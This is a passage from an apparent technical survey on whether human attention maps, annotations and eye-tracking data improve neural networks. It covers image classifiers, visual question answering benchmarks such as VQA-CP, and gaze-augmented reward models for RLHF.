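On faces, where the marks seemed to help most, a blob in the middle of the image worked better than the marks with every network design. Boyd and colleagues explain that they had aligned and cropped the faces, so the eyes, nose and mouth were always near the center. The network apparently needed to learn only that the middle matters, which doesn't require marking 1,821 images by hand.

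Random noise produced nearly half of the gain on faces. With one design, Inception, inverted maps raised the score from 0.555 to 0.662, over 70% of the gain from human maps, even though they directed the network away from everything people had marked. (On faces, inverted maps were worse than no maps for only one of the three designs, although the paper says they were always worse.) A good part of the improvement on faces must therefore come from regularization.

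The evidence from irises and X-rays is better. In both tasks, the human maps beat every alternative, the blob didn't help, and inverted maps hurt performance, reducing the X-ray networks to chance. The relevant details are in different places in different images, so a separate map for each image adds useful information. Even so, a plain outline of the iris gave more than a third of the gain that the human marks did.

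The scores for human maps also depend on tuning. The researchers searched over five versions of the loss and many values of α, separately for each design and task. With one setting for everything, human maps reached only 0.621 on faces, about the same as noise. The researchers ran the same search for the outlines but don't describe one for the wrong maps, which might have scored even higher with tuning.

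Another way to use the marks is to blur the parts of the training images that people left unmarked. On irises, this scored 0.888, barely better than training without marks. Using the marks in a loss instead leaves the unmarked parts intact, and the robot experiments also suggest that networks need them.

### Narrower attention with no target

Human maps carry two kinds of information: where to look and how much of the image to look at. Piland, Czajka and Sweet (2023), in *Improving Model's Focus Improves Performance of Deep Learning-Based Synthetic Face Detectors*, separated the two on the same fake-face test. They scaled the network's map so that its 49 cells *s<sub>i</sub>* add up to 1 and measured its spread by its entropy,

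$$H = -\sum_i s_i \ln s_i.$$

A map spread evenly over *n* cells has an entropy *H* of ln *n*, so *e<sup>H</sup>* gives the number of cells a map effectively covers. Ordinary networks covered about 38 cells, networks trained on human marks covered 27, and the marks themselves covered about 20.

Piland and colleagues then trained networks to match only the entropy of the human maps, with no information about where people had looked. This gave a ROC-AUC of 0.710, compared with 0.561 for ordinary training and 0.636 for training on the marks. The later tuning raised the score for marks with this network design to 0.714, so matching the entropy is at best about as good as training on the marks. Minimizing the entropy gave 0.758. A gentler version, which minimizes the logarithm of the entropy, gave 0.731, and adding the human marks to it gave 0.775, the best result.

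The locations may add at most a little once attention is narrow. The lead of 0.775 over 0.758 is about one and a half standard errors, with ten runs of each. Most of the benefit on faces came from concentrating attention on fewer places, regardless of which places the network chose.

### Later results from the same laboratory

A network that sorts images into real and fake picks the class with the higher score, so its decision depends on the difference between the two scores. The original loss, however, supervises only the map for the correct class. *Divisive Decisions* (Piland, Sweet and Czajka, 2025) tested ways to supervise both maps. One version matches the difference between the maps to the human marks. Another matches the correct class's map to the marks and the wrong class's map to their inverse. Both raised ROC-AUC on faces from 0.602 to 0.651 but lowered it on irises and X-rays.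 A third version, which trains the two maps to differ, gained 0.004 on irises, where scores varied by about 0.09. The extra supervision evidently does not improve results in general.

Hand marks also did badly when Dowling and colleagues compared them with gaze, testing networks only on types of iris attack they hadn't trained on. None of the three versions of the hand marks significantly improved detection of any of the seven types. In the 2024 experiments, the networks trained on seven types of attack and were tested on five, so many of the test attacks may have been of types they had trained on. Dowling and colleagues also point out that the annotators, who had been told to highlight five regions or features, may have marked some that didn't matter just to reach five.

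Marks show where the evidence is but don't describe it. Piland, Dowling and colleagues (2026), in *Generalist Multimodal LLMs Gain Biometric Expertise via Human Salience*, instead collected spoken descriptions, such as an expert's remark that the reflections in an eye were in the right places, which is hard to express as a heatmap. They put these descriptions into the prompts of general-purpose models, without training the models. On 224 iris images, Gemini 2.5 Pro with expert-informed prompts outperformed both a specialized network and human examiners.

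### Confounders built into the data

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues at Mila initially expected that networks generalize badly because they rely on the wrong parts of an image, and that correcting this would help. In *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (2019), they tested the idea on three datasets to which they had added confounders.

In the simplest task, each drawing contained either one cross or two. The training images also had a small box in the bottom left or right corner, depending on the class, and the test images swapped the corners. An ordinary network learned to classify by the box's position, so it got every test image wrong and had a ROC-AUC of 0.

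In the second dataset, the task was to detect an enlarged heart on X-rays from two hospital collections. In the training data, 90% of the sick patients came from one collection and 90% of the healthy ones from the other. The test data reversed this split. The "mask" was a circle that excluded the edges of the image, where the collections visibly differed.

The third dataset used pneumonia X-rays taken front to back or back to front. The direction matched the diagnosis 90% of the time in training, and this pairing was reversed in the test. This was the only dataset with regions marked by experts, who had drawn boxes around the signs of pneumonia.

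Viviano and colleagues compared five ways of using the masks. The simplest trains on images with the pixels outside the mask shuffled, then tests on whole images. Their own method, ActDiff, shows the network both versions and penalizes the difference between its internal features *o*:

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{class} + \lambda\,\lVert o(x_{masked}) - o(x)\rVert_2.$$

An adversarial version trains a second network to tell the two sets of features apart, while the first learns to make them indistinguishable. The other two methods, GradMask and Right for the Right Reasons (RRR), penalize gradients outside the mask, so small changes to those pixels should not affect the output.

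On the drawings, all five stopped the network from relying on the box, and networks whose maps overlapped more with the crosses generalized better. The results on the X-rays were different. In the table, "overlap" compares the mask with the regions whose removal changed the output most, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the tests with the confounder.

| Method | Heart, no confounder | Heart, confounder | Overlap | Pneumonia, no confounder | Pneumonia, confounder | Overlap |
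|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Shuffled background | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| ActDiff | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.04 |
| Adversarial | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| GradMask | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| RRR | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.08 |

The masks helped more when the confounder did more harm to ordinary training. With no confounder, they were useless or harmful. The hospital confounder lowered the ordinary network's score by 0.23, and the best method recovered 0.07 of that. The X-ray direction confounder lowered it by 0.56, and ActDiff recovered 0.48.

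But higher overlap didn't mean higher accuracy. On hearts, ActDiff moved the network's attention into the circle much more than shuffling did, but shuffling gave better accuracy. On pneumonia, ActDiff had the best accuracy under the confounder but tied for the lowest overlap. Viviano and colleagues concluded that a saliency map is a poor guide to whether a network will generalize.

### How far to trust the missing link

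The pneumonia result looks the most dramatic but is the least reliable. In an appendix, the researchers allowed much smaller values of λ when tuning ActDiff. The selected value was about 10⁻¹², which effectively switches the penalty off, yet ActDiff scored 0.71, even better than before. Something other than the penalty must have raised the score from 0.20. One possible cause is the learning rate, which was nearly 600 times lower than for the ordinary network. If the marks didn't cause the improvement, there's no reason to expect that attention moved toward them.

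The researchers had also chosen their settings using validation images with the same reversed confounder as the test images. When they repeated the work with λ fixed at 1 and validation images that resembled the training set, no method scored above 0.43 on pneumonia. The gains on hearts held up better, with shuffling scoring 0.78 and GradMask 0.74, against 0.64 for ordinary training. The repeated experiments are the ones to rely on, and they show what a developer could hope for without knowing how conditions will change, although the researchers recommend finding validation data from a different environment if possible.

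No method got the pneumonia networks to attend to the experts' boxes either. Overlap was between 0.04 and 0.08 for all of them, so this task can't show what would happen if a network did attend to the boxes. Viviano and colleagues warn against concluding that no relationship exists, because their samples were small and the shifts were extreme.

Viviano and colleagues' results are compatible with those from Notre Dame. Boyd and colleagues measured whether adding human maps raises average accuracy, while Viviano and colleagues asked whether the networks with better maps are the ones that generalize. Training can improve both the map and the score without the better map causing the better score. The fake-face results also fit this explanation, since the blob and entropy losses beat the human marks without using them.

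### Confounders with no place in the image

Viviano and colleagues suggest that the cause of poor generalization "may not always be spatially defined". Suppose that one hospital's scanner gives slightly higher contrast, and that this hospital treats more enlarged hearts. The contrast within the heart region then indicates which hospital took the picture. Even if a radiologist marks the heart perfectly and the network looks at nothing else, the network may still base its diagnosis on the scanner's contrast. Texture and image noise could cause the same trouble.

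The map is also hard to interpret because a convolutional network applies each filter across the whole image. A filter that learned to detect a useful texture inside the mask also responds to similar texture outside it. This may be why the networks trained on shuffled backgrounds seemed to rely on the patients' shoulders and still generalized better.

*Learning to Look* (Yang, Bhusal and Rastogi, 2025) gives a much cleaner example, using two altered versions of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. In DecoyMNIST, a gray patch at the edge of the image reveals which digit it shows. In ColoredMNIST, the digit's color reveals this, but the test images reverse the colors. Training with RRR, the penalty on gradients outside the marked region, scored 99.0% on DecoyMNIST, against 52.8% for ordinary training. On ColoredMNIST, both scored 0.1%. The penalty applies to the patch because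 it lies outside the digit, but not to the color, which covers the pixels the network is supposed to use.

### Marks made by a vision-language model

Yang and colleagues wanted to do without human marks. They gave the word "digit" to WeCLIP+, a vision-language model that highlights whatever a phrase names, and used its output as the target map. Their network first learns only to match the map, for 11 to 13 rounds of training, and then learns to classify as well. The loss is a KL divergence, but in the reverse direction from GazeAct's:

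$$D_{KL}(S\,\|\,G) = \sum_j S_j \ln\frac{S_j}{G_j}.$$

Here the network's own share *S<sub>j</sub>* weights each term, so attention to a place where the target map *G* is close to zero adds a very large penalty. This corrects the usual version, which penalizes distractions too lightly.

The method scored 96.2% on DecoyMNIST, a little below the three methods that used human annotation (97.2% to 99.0%). On ColoredMNIST it scored 64.9%, against 50.9% for the best of those methods.

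For this dataset, Yang and colleagues reduced the highlighted digit to a thin band along its edges, which should encourage the network to detect edges and therefore shape. This is probably why a map of places could help even though the confounder was a color. They knew that color was the problem and chose the map accordingly. For DecoyMNIST, their list of background words included "corner patch", which is the confounder itself. The model saved them from marking thousands of images, but a person still had to know what the network should ignore. They also chose settings partly by how well the network's map matched the target, which assumes the link that Viviano and colleagues failed to find on X-rays.

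General-purpose segmentation is less reliable on ordinary photographs. Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Attribution to Action*, trained classifiers on four photo collections, using outlines from the Segment Anything Model as target maps. That model finds objects without using information about the task. Accuracy was 0.1 to 2.7 points lower in all four collections than with the same training without maps. Target maps based on pixel brightness, which has no obvious connection to the task, did less harm and raised accuracy in one collection.

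Their own method, ALIGN, trains a second network to produce the masks. A mask counts as good if the classifier is confident when it sees only the region inside and unsure when it sees only the rest. When the researchers trained on one collection and tested on another, ALIGN had the best accuracy in 8 of 12 pairings. But it averaged 65.9%, against 64.6% for ordinary training, and in one pairing it did nearly 8 points worse. The masks also depend on which cues the classifier uses, much as in the robot method of Zhu and colleagues. If the classifier recognizes cars by the road beneath them, a mask that keeps the road will count as good.

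## Visual question answering: random maps worked as well

In visual question answering (VQA), a network receives a photograph and a question about it, such as "What is the man eating?", and picks an answer from a fixed list of a thousand or more. The network can often take a shortcut by guessing from the question alone. Wu and Mooney (2019), in *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering*, note that about 40% of questions beginning "what sport" have the answer "tennis", so a network can do fairly well on them by always answering "tennis". In 2019, two methods that used human attention maps to address this problem gained 7 to 10 points on a test designed to expose such guessing, but a year later another group got the same gains with random maps.

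### A test that changes the usual answers

In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) made the test, VQA-CP (for "changing priors"), by re-dividing an existing dataset. They grouped questions that had the same first few words and the same answer, then put each whole group into either the training set or the test set. In one version, the most common answer to questions starting "what sport" is "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test. Both sets contain the same kind of photographs, and the training set covers nearly all the words and answers in the test set, so a network that uses the image should still do well.

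Every network tested did much worse than on the original dataset. Accuracy fell from 59.7% to 36.3% for the winner of a 2016 VQA competition, and from 43.0% to 16.0% for a network given only the question.

### HINT and SCR

Both 2019 methods build on UpDn, a network in which an object detector finds a few dozen regions in the image and the question determines how much weight each region gets. Both can use attention maps from the VQA-HAT dataset. To collect these maps, researchers showed people a blurred image and a question and let them sharpen parts of the image with a mouse until they could answer. The maps are somewhere between gaze data and manual annotations.

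Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, had these maps for about 6% of the data. They first scored each region by comparing the average map value inside it, *E*<sub>in</sub>, with the average outside it, *E*<sub>out</sub>:

$$s = \frac{E_{in}}{E_{in}+E_{out}}.$$

The network's own score for a region, α, is the sum of the gradients of the correct answer's score with respect to that region's features. It measures how strongly small changes to the region would affect the answer. HINT goes through all pairs of regions and finds the set 𝒮 of pairs that the network ranks in the opposite order from people. It then adds the size of each disagreement to the ordinary loss:

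$$\mathcal L_{rank} = \sum_{(r',\,r)\in\mathcal S} \lvert \alpha_{r'} - \alpha_{r}\rvert.$$

This raised accuracy on VQA-CP from 39.5% to 46.7%. Applying the same ranking loss to the network's attention weights gave 39.4%, no gain. Selvaraju and colleagues argue that later layers need not use the regions that attention selects. When they hid regions one at a time, each region's effect on the answer had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the gradient scores and only 0.10 with the attention weights.

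SCR (self-critical reasoning) addresses a different mistake. A network asked what a man is eating may answer "hot dog" because that answer is so common in training, even when the region showing a banana strongly influences the score for the correct answer. SCR uses a set of regions likely to matter and requires at least one of them to influence the correct answer more than any region outside the set. It then penalizes the network if the most influential region in the set supports a higher-scoring wrong answer more than the correct one.

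Wu and Mooney reported that SCR scored 49.5% with regions taken from people's written explanations and 49.2% with regions from the VQA-HAT maps, against 39.7% for UpDn. But SCR still reached 48.5% when they took the regions from objects named in the question or answer, which required no extra human annotation.

### Inverted and random maps

In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) retrained both methods with deliberately wrong maps as controls. They took human scores from VQA-HAT maps for HINT and from written explanations for SCR. They then either inverted those scores, replacing each *s* with 1 − *s*, or gave the regions random scores. They averaged accuracy over five runs, and the table gives percentages on VQA-CP.

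| Training | Test, all questions | Yes/no | Number | Other | Training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn alone | 40.1 | 41.1 | 12.0 | 47.2 | 84.0 |
| HINT, human maps | 48.2 | 65.2 | 13.8 | 47.5 | 73.9 |
| HINT, inverted maps | 48.0 | 67.2 | 13.5 | 47.1 | 71.2 |
| HINT, random maps | 48.1 | 66.9 | 13.8 | 46.9 | 72.0 |
| SCR, human explanations | 49.1 | 70.3 | 11.5 | 48.0 | 75.9 |
| SCR, inverted | 49.2 | 73.4 | 11.5 | 46.4 | 75.7 |
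| SCR, random | 49.1 | 74.7 | 12.2 | 45.1 | 70.0 |
| Penalty without maps | 48.9 | 69.8 | 11.3 | 47.8 | 78.0 |

The human maps made no measurable difference to overall accuracy. Drawing new random scores on every pass through the data worked equally well (48.1% for HINT), so the scores didn't even need to stay the same from one pass to the next.

Shrestha and colleagues also checked whether the versions succeeded on the same questions. HINT with human maps and HINT with wrong maps were both right or both wrong on 90% to 92% of them. The researchers infer from this that the versions work in much the same way. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because HINT with human maps also matched plain UpDn on 84% of questions, while the two random versions matched each other on 97%. The human maps probably changed which questions the network got right, but it lost about as many correct answers as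 it gained.

The last row of the table comes from a penalty with no maps in it. It trains the network to give every possible answer a score of zero, alongside the ordinary training:

$$\mathcal L = \mathrm{BCE}(P, A) + \lambda\,\mathrm{BCE}(P, 0).$$

*P* is the network's list of scores, *A* is the list of correct scores, and BCE is binary cross-entropy, a standard measure of prediction error. Applying this to 1% of the training questions gave 48.9%, about as good as SCR.

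### Why any disturbance helps

Nearly all of the gain comes from yes/no questions. Plain UpDn gets 41% of them right, which is worse than random guessing. "No" is the more common answer in the training set, but "yes" is more common in the test set, so learning to favor "no" lowers a model's test score.

Suppose the wording of a question favors "no" by 2 points and the image favors "yes" by 1.5 (the numbers are invented). The network answers "no". If something halves the influence of the wording, the network answers "yes", which is usually right in this test, even though it has learned nothing new about the image. Shrestha and colleagues propose this explanation. It fits the fall in training accuracy from 84% to between 70% and 78%, since relying on the wording helped on the training questions.

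They add that a properly grounded network should improve on the training set too. That seems too strict, since a network that stops using a shortcut will lose some answers the shortcut got right, even if it now looks in the right place. The result on the original dataset is more convincing, because the usual answers there stay the same from training to test, so a network that forgets them should score lower. HINT did, with 61.3% using human maps and 59.5% using random ones, against 64.4% for UpDn.

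How the penalty weakens the habit is less clear. A network that minimized this loss perfectly would divide all its scores by 1 + λ, leaving the top answer unchanged. The gain must therefore come from how a short period of extra training disturbs the network, but nobody has worked out the details.

*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020), which shares three authors with the negative analysis, shows how easy the test is to exploit. For each type of question, the answer frequencies in the test set are roughly the inverse of those in training. A program that uses only the question type and picks answers at random, with the training frequencies inverted, gets 83% of yes/no questions right, beating every published method in the paper's comparison. Preventing a trained UpDn model from giving its top-ranked answer also raises its yes/no score from 43% to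 82%.

They also found that most researchers had used the test set to choose their settings and to decide when to stop training. Researchers who do this will tend to pick, without meaning to, whichever version has forgotten the right amount to score well on it.

Training further on the questions with human maps could also raise the score whatever the maps contain, because the answers to those questions happen to be distributed more like the test set's. This probably isn't the main cause, since the penalty also worked on random samples of the training set, reaching 48.5%.

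### What the human maps did change

The maps had some effect on which image regions the networks relied on. The rank correlation between HINT's region scores and people's was 0.10 with human maps, about 0.05 with random maps and 0.01 for plain UpDn. Shrestha and colleagues also counted a correct answer as properly grounded if the region with the most influence on it was among the three most relevant to people. With human maps, 29.76% of HINT's correct answers and 19.78% of SCR's were properly grounded, more than with wrong maps. If each image has the usual 36 regions, a random choice would meet this standard about 8% of the time, so this is progress, but most of the correct answers still depended most on a region outside people's top three.

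Although the totals were equal, SCR's results differed by question type. On the "other" questions, which have too many possible answers for lucky guessing, SCR scored 48.0% with human explanations and 45.1% with random regions. Random regions did better on yes/no questions by 4.4 points, and the two differences canceled out. The human explanations therefore seem to have protected the network from some damage, but the penalty without maps did almost as well, at 47.8%.

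### Proposed reporting standards

Shrestha and colleagues ask researchers who claim a benefit from human maps to

- train the same method on irrelevant and random maps;
- report accuracy on the training set as well as the test set;
- measure grounding over the whole test set, because it's always possible to find a few images where the network looks in the right place;
- use datasets that identify the relevant regions for every question, or tasks in which the network has to point to its answer.

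Teney and colleagues add that researchers should

- test one trained network in both familiar and changed conditions, using 8,000 held-out training questions for the familiar ones (the usual practice was to retrain on the original dataset, which hid the damage);
- concentrate on the "other" questions;
- tune the baseline as carefully as the new method, and average small gains over several runs;
- show that the effect of a penalty varies with its weight.

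They recommend that future datasets include several kinds and degrees of distribution shift, so that a trick that works on one will fail on another.

### When wrong maps hurt

*VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) followed most of this advice and got a different result. Besides training a network to answer correctly, its method trains it to give the right answer when given only the important regions, to answer with low confidence when given only the unimportant ones, to give unimportant regions no influence, and to match the human ranking of regions. The study changed the usual answers less completely than VQA-CP does, chose its settings on data resembling the training set, and scored only "other" questions on VQA-HAT. The table gives accuracy in the changed conditions.

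| Dataset | UpDn | HINT | SCR | VisFIS | VisFIS, random maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-XAI | 36.8 | 38.0 | 37.3 | 43.8 | 33.3 |
| GQA | 31.8 | 32.0 | 31.6 | 34.9 | 29.9 |
| VQA-HAT | 28.8 | 27.4 | 28.3 | 31.2 | 27.5 |

HINT and SCR barely differ from plain UpDn here, as one would expect if their earlier gains came from a quirk of VQA-CP. VisFIS beats UpDn on all three datasets but does worse than UpDn when given random maps. Random maps therefore work as well only with certain losses on a certain test. Wrong maps also hurt performance in other tasks, as with GazeAct's robot arms and the inverted maps for irises and X-rays.

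Random maps train the network to answer from regions that may not contain the answer, so a fairer control for VisFIS is to hide random regions during training without using a map. This reached 39.1% on CLEVR-XAI, a gain about a third as large as VisFIS's.

VisFIS also reduced the drop under shift on CLEVR-XAI, from 34.6 points to 29.0. On GQA the drop stayed at about 20 points, and on VQA-HAT it fell from 8.8 to 7.5. CLEVR-XAI's scenes are computer-generated, and its maps, like GQA's, come from records of which objects each question refers to. Only the VQA-HAT maps record where people chose to look, and VisFIS gained least on that dataset.

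Ying and colleagues then asked whether measures of good reasoning, such as accuracy with only the important regions visible, could predict a network's accuracy in changed conditions. Ordinary accuracy in familiar conditions correlated at 0.86 with accuracy in changed ones, and adding these measures did not improve the prediction.

### Were the maps pointing at anything?

Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, argue that earlier experiments had given maps little chance to work. These networks receive only the object detector's output. If the detector misidentifies a cow, a map that highlights the cow's position trains the network to connect the answer "cow" with the wrong object. In their GQA experiments, only 30% of training questions came with all the relevant information. The usual way of matching maps to detected objects also marked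 5.4 objects per question as relevant, when only 2.6 were.

They corrected the missing or mislabeled objects in the training data and tested on questions for which the detector had found everything relevant. In changed conditions, UpDn's accuracy rose from 55.9% to 62.5% without any maps. Adding maps to the corrected data raised it to 64.2% with HINT, 64.3% with SCR and 68.8% with VisFIS. Even directly aligning attention weights, which had failed in 2019, raised it to 66.2%. With the uncorrected data, these methods had changed accuracy by between −1.1 and +1.7 points.

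So maps can help more than the negative analysis suggested. But correcting the data helped more than adding maps with any of the four methods, though VisFIS came close. Testing random maps on the corrected data would show how much of the remaining gain depends on pointing at the right objects. The corrections didn't consistently help on VQA-HAT, where better grounding often didn't improve accuracy. Reich and Schultz think this is partly because the dataset's questions require common sense and refer less clearly to particular objects.

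Their second paper, *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* (2024), examines the tests themselves. If a test requires visual grounding, a network should almost never answer correctly without relying on the relevant objects. On VQA-CP, UpDn answered 36% of questions correctly with bad grounding and only 14% with good grounding. Two tests based on GQA had the same fault, so a high score on any of the three is little evidence that a network relied on the relevant objects.

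Reich and Schultz therefore built a test called GQA-AUG, which alters little besides the relevant evidence. They took questions whose answer is an object in the image, such as a cat, and changed that object in the network's input to a dog or a bird without changing the question. This was easy because their networks receive a written description of each object, converted to numbers, instead of pixels. UpDn answered only 16% of the altered questions correctly. It answered fewer than 4% of them correctly with bad grounding, so guessing no longer worked.

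Training on corrected object descriptions raised UpDn's score to 64%, while its accuracy on the unaltered questions rose only from 40.1% to 41.7%. This training used no attention loss, but it did use knowledge of which objects each question was about to make sure the input contained the evidence.

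## Reading patterns in reward models for language models

Companies train chatbots partly on people's choices between answers. An annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. A reward model learns from many such picks to give any answer a score, and the chatbot then learns to write answers that score highly. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). For a prompt *x*, a chosen answer *y<sub>w</sub>* and a rejected answer *y<sub>l</sub>*, the reward model *r* minimizes

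$$\mathcal L = -\ln \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where σ turns the gap between the two scores into a probability that people prefer the first. The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal and 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by 2.

When annotators pick the better answer, they judge each answer as a whole, so their pick doesn't show whether they objected to a wrong date in the second sentence or to the tone throughout. Eye movements might show this, because readers slow down and go back when something is wrong. *AlEYEgnment* (Bondar, Reich and Jäger, 2025) cites evidence that grammatical errors disrupt reading where they occur, and that worse errors disrupt it more. Reading time is ambiguous, though, because people also linger on words that are long, rare or interesting.

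### GazeReward

In *Seeing Eye to AI*, a 2024 preprint later accepted at the ICLR 2025 conference, Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues built a reward model called GazeReward on this idea. They used two existing models, rather than eye tracking, to predict how long a reader would spend on each token (a word or piece of a word) in each prompt and answer. One model predicts only the total reading time. The other also predicts the length of the first fixation, the number of fixations, the time before the eyes move on to the right, and the share of readers who look at the word. Both were trained on public eye-tracking datasets, each with 12 to 84 readers.

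A small network turns these numbers into a vector the same size as the language model's token vectors. One version, GazeConcat, places the gaze vectors in front of the text, and the other, GazeAdd, adds each gaze vector to its token's vector. Because gaze is an extra input in both versions, the finished reward model still needs the predictor.

The table shows how often each reward model scored the preferred answer higher, as a percentage averaged over three runs. Guessing would give 50%.

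| Base model | OASST1, text only | OASST1, best gaze version | HelpSteer2, text only | HelpSteer2, best gaze version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 65.9 | 70.2 | 54.7 | 62.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 65.5 | 71.5 | 53.3 | 62.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 66.3 | 71.0 | 54.1 | 58.7 |

The paper's "over 10%" is a relative gain; in percentage points, these gains range from 4.3 to 9.1. Picking the best gaze version inflates these figures, but all 30 combinations of dataset, base model and gaze version beat text alone, so the improvement is probably real. However, the text-only models were weak. Each was trained on about 6,000 pairs, and on HelpSteer2 they did little better than guessing, which left a lot of room for any extra information to help.

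### Gaze computed from the text

GazeReward's predictor computes gaze features from the text alone, so they are the same for every reader. If two people read the same two answers and prefer different ones, these features can't show why, though the readers' own eye movements might.

If *X* is the text, *Y* the annotator's choice and *G* = *g*(*X*) the generated gaze, then

$$P(Y \mid X, G) = P(Y \mid X).$$

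*G* adds no information about the choice beyond what is in the text. The only feedback anyone gave on these answers was the original click, although Lopez-Cardona and colleagues call their features implicit feedback.

Generated gaze can still help, since a reward model with 6,000 examples won't find everything useful in the text by itself. The predictor adds a prior, learned from other people's reading, about which words tend to take effort. Predicted gaze helped the robot arms too, though less than the operator's own. It's unclear whether this prior about words contains much beyond simple facts about them. *Enhancing RLHF with Human Gaze Modeling* (Galliamov, Titov and Pershin, 2025) averaged its predictor's output by part of speech. Verbs scored 0.27 and nouns 0.23, against 0.04 for words like "the" and 0.01 for "to". An ordinary grammar tagger could reproduce a good part of that pattern.

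So the natural control is to replace the reading times with word length and word frequency. Another is to shuffle the reading times among the words. Shuffling is especially important for GazeConcat, which roughly doubles the length of the input and so gives the network more room for computation whatever the values are. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues report neither control. Given the results with random maps in visual question answering, the gain may not come from the content of the gaze features.

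### Spreading reading time over neighboring words

Readers take in more than the word they are looking at. In English, they pick up information from about 3 or 4 letters to the left of the fixation and 14 or 15 to the right. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling*, added this to GazeReward by sharing each token's predicted reading time with its neighbors. The share that token *j* passes to token *i* is proportional to

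$$k_{j\to i} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(i-j)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

with one width σ for tokens to the left and another for tokens to the right. The shares add up to 1, so the total reading time stays the same. The reward model learns both widths during training. In the most accurate configuration on OASST1, they averaged 0.80 tokens to the left and 3.47 to the right. With those widths, a token in the middle of a long text keeps about 19% of its reading time, passes 9% back and passes 72% forward.

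On OASST1, this raised GazeConcat's accuracy from 68.4% to 74.7% with Llama 3 8B Instruct and from 69.2% to 74.8% with Llama 3 8B. GazeAdd gained less than 2 points with either model. With GazeConcat and Llama 3 8B, accuracy rose from 59.5% to 62.6% on HelpSteer2 and from 65.7% to 74.2% on UltraFeedback, a larger dataset. The baseline in each comparison is the original form of gaze input, and Lee and colleagues don't report results for a text-only model.

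They did test other ways of spreading the reading time, which is more informative.

| Where a token's reading time goes (OASST1, Llama 3 8B) | Accuracy | Standard deviation over six runs |
|---|---|---|
| Stays on the token | 69.2% | 4.9 |
| Evenly over one token to the left and four to the right | 70.2% | 1.2 |
| Fixed curve, four times wider to the right | 71.5% | 2.3 |
| Learned curve, same width on both sides | 74.2% | 1.9 |
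| Learned curve, separate widths | 74.8% | 1.3 |

The lopsided shape, the part taken from human reading, added 0.6 points, less than the standard error of that difference. On HelpSteer2, accuracy rose even though the learned curve reached further left than right, the opposite of the human pattern. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from smoothing the numbers by a learned amount. Lee and colleagues suggest that a high value on a single token makes training unstable, which fits the large variation between runs in the first row.

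Smoothing may also matter more than adding gaze did. In the GazeReward paper, the matching model went from 65.5% with text alone to 69.3% with reading times, a gain of 3.8 points. Smoothing those reading times then added 5.6 points, though the comparison is rough because the two papers prepared the data slightly differently. Smoothed word lengths might do just as well and would be much easier to produce. The smoothed reading times are still computed from the text, so they don't contain anything about the annotator either.

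### What recorded gaze adds

*OASST-ETC Dataset* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) provides the kind of data that GazeReward lacked. An eye tracker recorded 24 people as they read pairs of answers from OASST1 and chose between them. The corpus covers 360 prompts, divided among groups of three readers.

People spent slightly longer per word on the rejected answers. The average difference within a pair was 0.20 standard deviations for total reading time, 0.18 for the first fixation and 0.17 for the number of fixations. If the differences follow a bell curve, picking the more slowly read answer as the rejected one would be right for about 58% of pairs.

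The researchers then generated gaze for the same answers using one of GazeReward's predictors. The difference in total reading time shrank to 0.12, enough to guess correctly about 55% of the time, and the difference in the number of fixations fell to 0.06, which was not significant. For the first fixation, though, the difference was as large with generated gaze as with recorded gaze (0.22). Total reading time and the number of fixations both include rereading, so the predictor may capture the first look at a word fairly well but miss rereading, where a reader's own reaction should show most. In the 107 pairs the paper classes as unanimous, all three differences were significant with recorded gaze and none was with generated gaze, although the first-fixation effects were again almost equal (0.20 and 0.19).

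The recorded differences may have little to do with judgment. The preferred answers were longer, and people may skim a long answer, which lowers the time per word. The labels "preferred" and "rejected" also came from the original dataset, not from the people whose eyes were tracked, so the comparison can't show whether a reader's gaze reveals that reader's own choice. *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation* (2026) reports that recorded gaze can do this for pictures. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues did not train a reward model on the recordings.

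Bondar and colleagues trained a language model on recorded gaze for the simpler task of judging whether a sentence is grammatical. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected texts without a separate reward model. *The Pupil Becomes the Master* (Kiegeland et al., 2024) had earlier combined DPO with eye tracking to control the sentiment of generated text.

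The training data was 153 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, with gaze from 38 readers. Each reader saw only one sentence of a pair. For each pair, the researchers matched a reader of the grammatical sentence with a reader of the other one, 20 times over, and added this term to the loss:

$$\ell = \cos(h^1, h^0)\,\lVert g^1 - g^0 \rVert_2.$$

*h*¹ and *h*⁰ are the model's internal summaries of the two sentences, and *g*¹ and *g*⁰ are lists of gaze measures such as reading time and number of fixations. The cosine is high when the summaries are similar, so training pushes them apart, and pushes harder when the two readers' gaze differed more. The model doesn't need gaze data at test time.

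| Training | Accuracy, familiar kinds of sentence | Accuracy, unfamiliar kinds | Drop under shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Mistral 7B) | 76.62% | 72.87% | 3.75 |
| DPO, text only | 72.60% | 67.20% | 5.40 |
| DPO, extra term without gaze | 76.24% | 73.74% | 2.50 |
| DPO, individual gaze | 80.17% | 79.33% | 0.84 |
| DPO, individual gaze, counts only | 79.53% | 78.79% | 0.74 |
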